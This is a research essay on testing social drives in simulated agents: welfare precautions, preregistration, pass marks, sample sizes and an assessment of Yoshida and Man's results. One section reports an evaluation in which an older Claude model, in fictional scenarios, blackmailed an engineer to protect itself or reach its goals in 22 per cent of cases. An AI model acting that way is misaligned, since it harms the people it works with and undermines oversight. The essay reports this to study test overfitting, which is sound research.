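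Birch (2025), in *Précis of The Edge of Sentience*, assumes that disagreement about sentience will continue. He asks whether a system is a sentience candidate, an investigation priority or neither, rather than whether it is sentient. In his view, failing to consider precautions for a candidate is negligent, and the precautions should be proportionate. *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, a critical review of Birch's book, quotes his principle that suffering is gratuitous if the activity causing it is indefensible or the precautions are inadequate. A neglect trial would therefore need both a good reason and adequate precautions. According to the blog post *The edge of sentience in AI*, Birch prefers oversight and licensing to a moratorium.

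Mikeda sets specific duties for researchers based on evidence about five aspects of a system: consciousness, good or bad feelings, awareness of its own thinking, a continuing sense of self, and agency. One version counts the aspects for which there is some evidence, so the food-sharing agent's simple goals might be enough for the lowest level of protection, which requires researchers to document the design and avoid needless harm. Another version requires evidence of consciousness first, so the agent would probably get no protection.

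Researchers might need consent before modifying a simulated infant that has self-monitoring, lasting memories and its own goals. Since an infant cannot consent, this requirement would rule out most lesion experiments on the agents that most resemble children.

### Replacement, reduction and refinement

Animal researchers follow the Three Rs: replace animals where possible, reduce the number used, and refine procedures to cause less harm. Tomasik applies them to reinforcement learning, and Butlin and Lappas recommend them as a model for experiments on AI systems that may be conscious.

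**Replacement** means using the simplest system that can answer the question. Value iteration can find some faults in a reward function without any learner. In the shock-and-lever experiment, the companion is a script that learns nothing, so the main concern is the few shocks the learner receives. A grid-world agent can show whether sympathy fades with experience, and the infant might be necessary only for questions about attachment or a growing body. However, results from a simple agent may not carry over to an AGI.

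**Reduction** means raising fewer agents, but too few can make a trial pointless. Suppose the agents match the children in the Romanian study, with secure attachment in 18 per cent of those that stay neglected and 49 per cent of those that move to a responsive caregiver. A standard statistical test would then have roughly these chances of detecting the difference:

| Agents in each group | Chance of detecting the difference |
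|---|---|
| 10 | 30% |
| 20 | 55% |
| 35 | 80% |

A trial with ten agents in each group would cause the neglect but probably not answer the question. Researchers can avoid more runs by sharing their records, or by planning to check the results partway through and stop if the answer is clear. Starting both groups from copies of the same agents also reduces chance variation, so they need fewer runs. However, Mikeda treats each running copy as a separate subject, so a pair of copies counts as two agents.

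Simulated evolution creates far more agents than any other part of the test. Trying 54,000 reward functions in 200 worlds each, as in the earlier calculation, requires simulating 10.8 million lifetimes, many of them for agents with drives that work badly. Researchers should therefore run such searches only with very simple learners.

**Refinement** means making each trial less harmful. Tomasik suggests replacing punishments with rewards, but by his own argument, adding a constant to every reward may not reduce the harm. Dividing every reward by ten has the same weakness, because the agent's preferences stay the same. Making the bad periods shorter and rarer is more useful. Researchers can weaken a signal before trying to remove it, and end a still-face trial as soon as they have measured the reaction. They can also save an agent at the end instead of deleting it, which takes little storage.

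Shortening the agents' distress makes some trials less realistic. The children who moved to foster families after 20 months had spent most of their lives in institutions, and a few simulated hours of neglect can't reproduce that.

Researchers also need a stopping rule, such as ending the neglect if an agent's energy stays below a set level for 500 steps. The rule can bias the result. Suppose 6 of 20 neglected agents trigger it, and 7 of the other 14 become securely attached. The rate of secure attachment is 50 per cent if the six are left out and 35 per cent if they are counted as insecure. The researchers should decide how to count such agents before the trial begins.

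### Outside review

Researchers who have spent years on a simulated infant are poorly placed to judge whether it suffers. In a set of voluntary principles, Butlin and Lappas recommend adding capacities gradually, assessing systems at several stages, and asking independent experts to audit the assessments and advise on whether to continue. They also recommend that an organisation generally pause the work if it comes to believe it has built a conscious system by accident.

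For a food-sharing agent, a short written record of the design and the number of runs would probably be enough. For the infant, reviewers should approve each new capacity and each kind of distress in advance. They would need to know what decision the trial will inform, why a simpler agent would not do, how long the distress could last, and who can stop it. At least one reviewer should be someone who doubts that machines can feel, because needless restrictions can also do harm by delaying research that could make AGI safer.

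Butlin and Lappas advise against publishing the full technical details of a system believed to be conscious, because others might copy and mistreat it. But other laboratories need those details to check a surprising result. One compromise is to give the details only to vetted researchers, who would repeat the most important trials under the same welfare rules.

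## Setting the conditions for a pass

Researchers should decide what counts as a pass before they raise any agents. If 14 of 20 agents with a sympathy drive pull the lever to spare a companion, people can call the design a success because most agents helped or a failure because six did not. A threshold set in advance would settle the argument. It would also help the welfare reviewers, who cannot judge whether a neglect trial is worth the possible harm until they know what result would answer the question.

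### Writing the conditions first

In *preregistration*, researchers publish their hypotheses, methods and planned analysis before they collect any data. Psychologists adopted it during a crisis of confidence in their field. One project repeated a set of published studies and found statistically significant results in only 36 per cent of the repeats, compared with 97 per cent of the originals.

In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) argues that experiments on AI agents especially need preregistration because they are so easy to rerun. Vaccaro tested language models for anchoring, the tendency to pull an estimate towards a number seen beforehand. Across 2,430 combinations of model, wording and other reasonable choices, the results ranged from strong human-like anchoring to the opposite effect. A researcher could therefore pick three models that happened to agree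 and present them as proof that the effect was robust.

Agents trained from scratch have no prompts to reword, but their programmers can vary the strength of the drive, the learning rate, how much an agent loses by helping, and what counts as help. If a drive has no effect and a researcher tests 20 independent variants at the usual 5 per cent threshold, the chance that at least one looks significant is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent.

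The registration should therefore include the code for the drive, the worlds, the learning algorithm, the number of runs, the rule for excluding runs and the pass marks. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) suggests stating the range of settings researchers will search or how they will tune them. Vaccaro also asks for the history of pilot trials, including how many versions the researchers tried. Plans can still adapt to early results if the registration includes the rule for doing so, such as doubling the food supply if more than half of the pilot agents starve.

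Some economists who use language models as experimental subjects see little benefit in registering an experiment that costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that the low cost makes it easy to search for a flattering result. A more serious objection is that researchers could explore in private and then register whatever worked. Vaccaro accepts that registration cannot prevent lying, though it leaves a record that makes lying riskier. With simulations, a second laboratory can add a further safeguard by repeating the registered experiment with random starting points that nobody knew at the time of registration.

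### Success for each question

The design works as described if agents in the registered worlds behave as its author predicted, and do so because of the parts the author holds responsible. The behavior does not have to be kind, so a spite drive that reliably produces spite would pass.

To explain human development, a design has to meet Byrnes's much higher standard of readable pseudocode that fits behaviour, evolution and neuroscience. Comparisons with children can test the fit to behaviour, and simulated selection can show that a drive could have spread, but no simulation can show that the brain contains the proposed circuit.

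Testing whether the brain contains the proposed circuit takes experiments on brains, and Byrnes proposes one in *Neuroscience of human social instincts*. Neuroscientists would first find one of the inborn detectors for other people, such as the face detector, then trace which groups of cells it connects to and study each group as a candidate for the social attention reflex. If a thorough search found no such cells, that would be strong evidence against the circuit, even if the simulated agents behaved much like children.

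Byrnes does not want to copy every human instinct into an AGI, so a perfect match with humans is not the goal. He argues that an AGI with its friend-or-enemy setting fixed at "friend" could still oppose bullies, out of sympathy for their victims. An agent that enjoyed its rivals' misfortunes as much as people do would model humans more accurately but would be a worse design to follow for an AGI.

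The pass marks for an AGI should therefore describe the behaviour its makers want. Byrnes currently favours an AGI that wants to work out the truth about the dangers of superintelligence and tell people, even when they would rather hear something else. None of the six measures on the sample comparison sheet covers this. In a simple test, only the agent would know which box holds food, and a companion would smile whenever the agent pointed to the wrong one. Byrnes also wants a full plan to list its assumptions, with a test for each, so a drive could pass only as part of such a plan.

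### A graded set of conditions

The pass marks below are illustrative. The last column gives the questions for which each condition matters.

| Condition | Possible pass mark | Reason | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beats the no-drive control | Agents help at least 20 percentage points more often than agents with the same upbringing and no drive | Upbringing alone can produce helping | All three |
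| Beats the simplest rival reward | Agents still help where the rival reward predicts that they won't | A liking for novelty or contented squeaks may be enough | Human development, AGI |
| Reproduces the order and spread of human milestones | The order matches in 90 per cent of runs, and agents differ from each other about as much as children do | An average can match when no individual does | Human development |
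| Predicts data not used in the design | Researchers publish the prediction before anyone measures the behaviour | Designers can adjust a drive to fit what they already know | Human development |
| Shows the predicted lesion deficits | Each lesion removes the ability named in advance and spares the others | A part may contribute nothing | All three |
| Holds across algorithms | The drive works in three of four very different learners without retuning | Nobody knows how an AGI will learn | AGI |
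| Has known failure conditions | Researchers say in advance where the drive will fail, and it fails there | Users need to know where to stop relying on it | AGI |

The first pass mark is a minimum difference because, with 20,000 runs in each group, even one percentage point would be statistically significant. The milestones condition covers spread as well as order because, as with the artificial chicks, a matching average could hide very different individuals.

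Byrnes thinks people have an inborn reaction that raises their arousal around someone tall, and that higher arousal makes another person's approval more rewarding. If so, people should care slightly more about a compliment from a tall stranger than about the same compliment from a short one. Researchers could test this new prediction by filming one actor and varying the actor's apparent height. The effect might be small. Young children would be better subjects than adults, who may have learned to associate height with importance.

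He also noticed that his own sketch of a circuit for the "drive to feel feared" might reward its owner when a friend submits to a bully who is threatening them both. He suggests switching the circuit off whenever its owner is afraid. A programmer could build both versions and check that the fault appears only in the original. Confirming the predicted failure would be good evidence that the designer understands the circuit.

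### How many runs are enough?

Suppose a drive works in 20 runs out of 20. If its true failure rate is f, the chance of n good runs in a row is (1 − f)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that the result leaves open at 95 per cent confidence is the one at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 20 runs, f is 0.139, so the drive could still fail about one time in seven. For larger numbers of runs, f is approximately 3/n.

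| Runs with no failures | Failure rate still possible | Training steps, at 20 million a run |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 400 million |
| 100 | 3% | 2 billion |
| 300 | Just under 1% | 6 billion |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 60 billion |

An agent that fails 5 per cent of the time, a rate like the one in the aintelope team's benchmarks, would still pass all of 20 runs 36 per cent of the time. With one failure in 300 runs, the true failure rate could be as high as 1.6 per cent, and it would take about 475 runs in total, with no second failure, to bring that upper limit below 1 per cent. Researchers must count the failed run, because if they start a new batch after each failure, they will eventually get a clean one by luck.

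The runs also have to be independent. Testing 15 agents 20 times each produces 300 results from only 15 upbringings, and an agent that learned the wrong goal may fail all 20 of its tests. Getting 300 independent results would require raising 300 agents, which is hard to justify if they might be able to suffer. Researchers may therefore have to limit large samples to simple agents and accept a weaker claim about complex ones.

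Even 300 perfect runs establish a failure rate only for the kinds of world sampled. If the drive fails only in a situation that arises in one world in 1,000, there is a 74 per cent chance that none of the 300 runs will include it. If the worlds contain no drug that produces bliss, the runs provide no evidence about what the agent would do with one. Random sampling also understates the danger from a capable agent, which may seek out the rare situation or create it. And although a 1 per cent failure rate is respectable in a study, it would be alarming in an AGI.

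### Training to the test

A high score means less once the test has influenced the design. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a clear case from language models. The test put an older version of Anthropic's Claude in fictional situations where it could protect itself or reach its goal by acting badly, for example by blackmailing an engineer. It acted badly 22 per cent of the time.

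The researchers then trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations, which lowered the rate to 15 per cent. Examples that also included careful ethical reasoning lowered it to 3 per cent, and about three times as much of that data lowered it to roughly 1 per cent. But training on cases like the test did not reduce bad behaviour on separate audits. The model did better on the test without becoming much safer in general, which made the test less useful for finding problems.

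Training transferred better when the examples showed a user facing the dilemma and the AI giving advice. With about a twenty-eighth of the data, the model did as well on the original test and better on a broad assessment of its behaviour. This suggests that tests for a social drive should be very different from the agents' upbringing. If every simulated nursery contains a lever that spares a companion pain, an agent that pulls a similar lever in a test gives little evidence of sympathy.

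Researchers can overfit to a test without training on it, by choosing the best of many designs. Suppose 20 designs each lead agents to help in 60 per cent of runs on average, and researchers run each design 20 times. The best design will typically score about 80 per cent by luck, but it should score about 60 per cent in a fresh set of runs.

One remedy is to have a separate team write a second set of tests and keep it secret until the design is final. The registration can set the largest acceptable gap between the scores on the two sets, such as ten percentage points. Once the designers have seen their results on the secret tests, the next version of the design needs new ones. Secret tests also cover only what their writers thought of. Kutasov and colleagues express the same reservation about a later Claude model that scored zero on the blackmail test.

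### Looking behind the score

Agents can earn the same score in different ways. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, propose *behavioural tests* to tell these apart. Let M(π) be the score of a policy π, and φ(π) the property that researchers care about. If two policies have the same M but a different φ, the score does not identify the property. A behavioural test adds a measurement, B(π), of what the agents do along the way, chosen so that B differs whenever φ does.

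In robotics experiments, a simple oscillator that moved a simulated robot's legs in a fixed rhythm and ignored its sensors was competitive with learned controllers on standard benchmarks. When researchers added noise to the sensors, the learned controllers got much worse, while the oscillator was unaffected. Similarly, a Possessor can keep its Partner alive by feeding it on a fixed schedule, without responding to its hunger. To detect this, the experimenter can make the Partner hungrier than usual and see whether the Possessor feeds it more often.

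Cherep and colleagues see studying internal mechanisms as a complement to such tests. There are good reasons to require both. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, argues that a finite set of behavioural tests can limit what we should expect under the tested conditions but cannot identify the goal behind the behaviour. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found supporting evidence in language models, where two models with identical final training could adopt different values if they had earlier been trained on different documents about how they should behave.

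For Byrnes's circuit, the internal condition could be that p, the agent's reading of its companion's pleasure, correlates at 0.8 or higher with the companion's true state, including in situations new to the agent. This would catch some agents that help for the wrong reason. It would miss an agent whose p is accurate but doesn't influence its behavior, so the lesion tests are still necessary. Researchers can also overfit an internal measure by adjusting the design until the correlation passes.

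### A verdict on Yoshida and Man

Yoshida and Man set out to find what makes homeostatic agents help each other. They did not claim to explain children or to offer a design for an AGI, so most of the gaps below are work that nobody has done yet.

| Condition | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Beats the no-drive control | Coupled agents kept their partners alive far longer in all three worlds | Pass |
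| Beats the simplest rival reward | No comparison with another social reward | Not tested |
| Order and spread of human milestones | No human data | Not tested |
| Predicts data not used in the design | An experiment on monkeys inspired the first world, but there was no comparison with animals | Not tested |
| Predicted lesion deficits | Removing the coupling ended the helping; leaving the decoder untrained only reduced it in the row of squares | Mixed |
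| Holds across algorithms | PPO only | Not tested |
| Known failure conditions | Agents that could not see the partner's energy fed it indiscriminately; no count of failed runs | Partial |

In the row of squares, training the decoder clearly helped full agents, but its effect on affective agents is uncertain. Full agents lasted an average of 2,625 ± 499 steps with a trained decoder and 1,125 ± 802 steps with an untrained decoder and otherwise the same inputs. These ranges, based on 95 per cent margins, do not overlap. For affective agents, the figures were 2,147 ± 558 and 1,628 ± 795, and the ranges overlap substantially.

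The wide margins also make the untrained decoder's surprising success hard to interpret. A margin of 802 across 20 runs implies a standard deviation of about 1,700 steps, which is larger than the average itself. Sixteen agents that hardly helped and lasted 350 steps, plus four that lasted about 4,200, would produce almost the same figures. The average may therefore reflect a few lucky agents rather than moderate success in all of them. The results of individual runs are needed to settle this and to calculate a failure rate for the trained agents, but the paper gives only averages and margins. Even 20 successes in 20 runs would have been consistent with a failure rate as high as 14 per cent.

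On the first question, the coupling works as described in three small worlds with one algorithm, but the decoder's role is only partly confirmed. The experiment does not answer the other two questions. Publishing the individual runs would be the easiest improvement. After that, the most useful addition would be a comparison agent that gets a fixed reward each time it hands over food, whatever its partner's state. Both agents should feed a hungry partner. When the partner has already had more than enough, the comparison agent should still hand over food, while the coupled agent should keep it if it can see the partner's energy.
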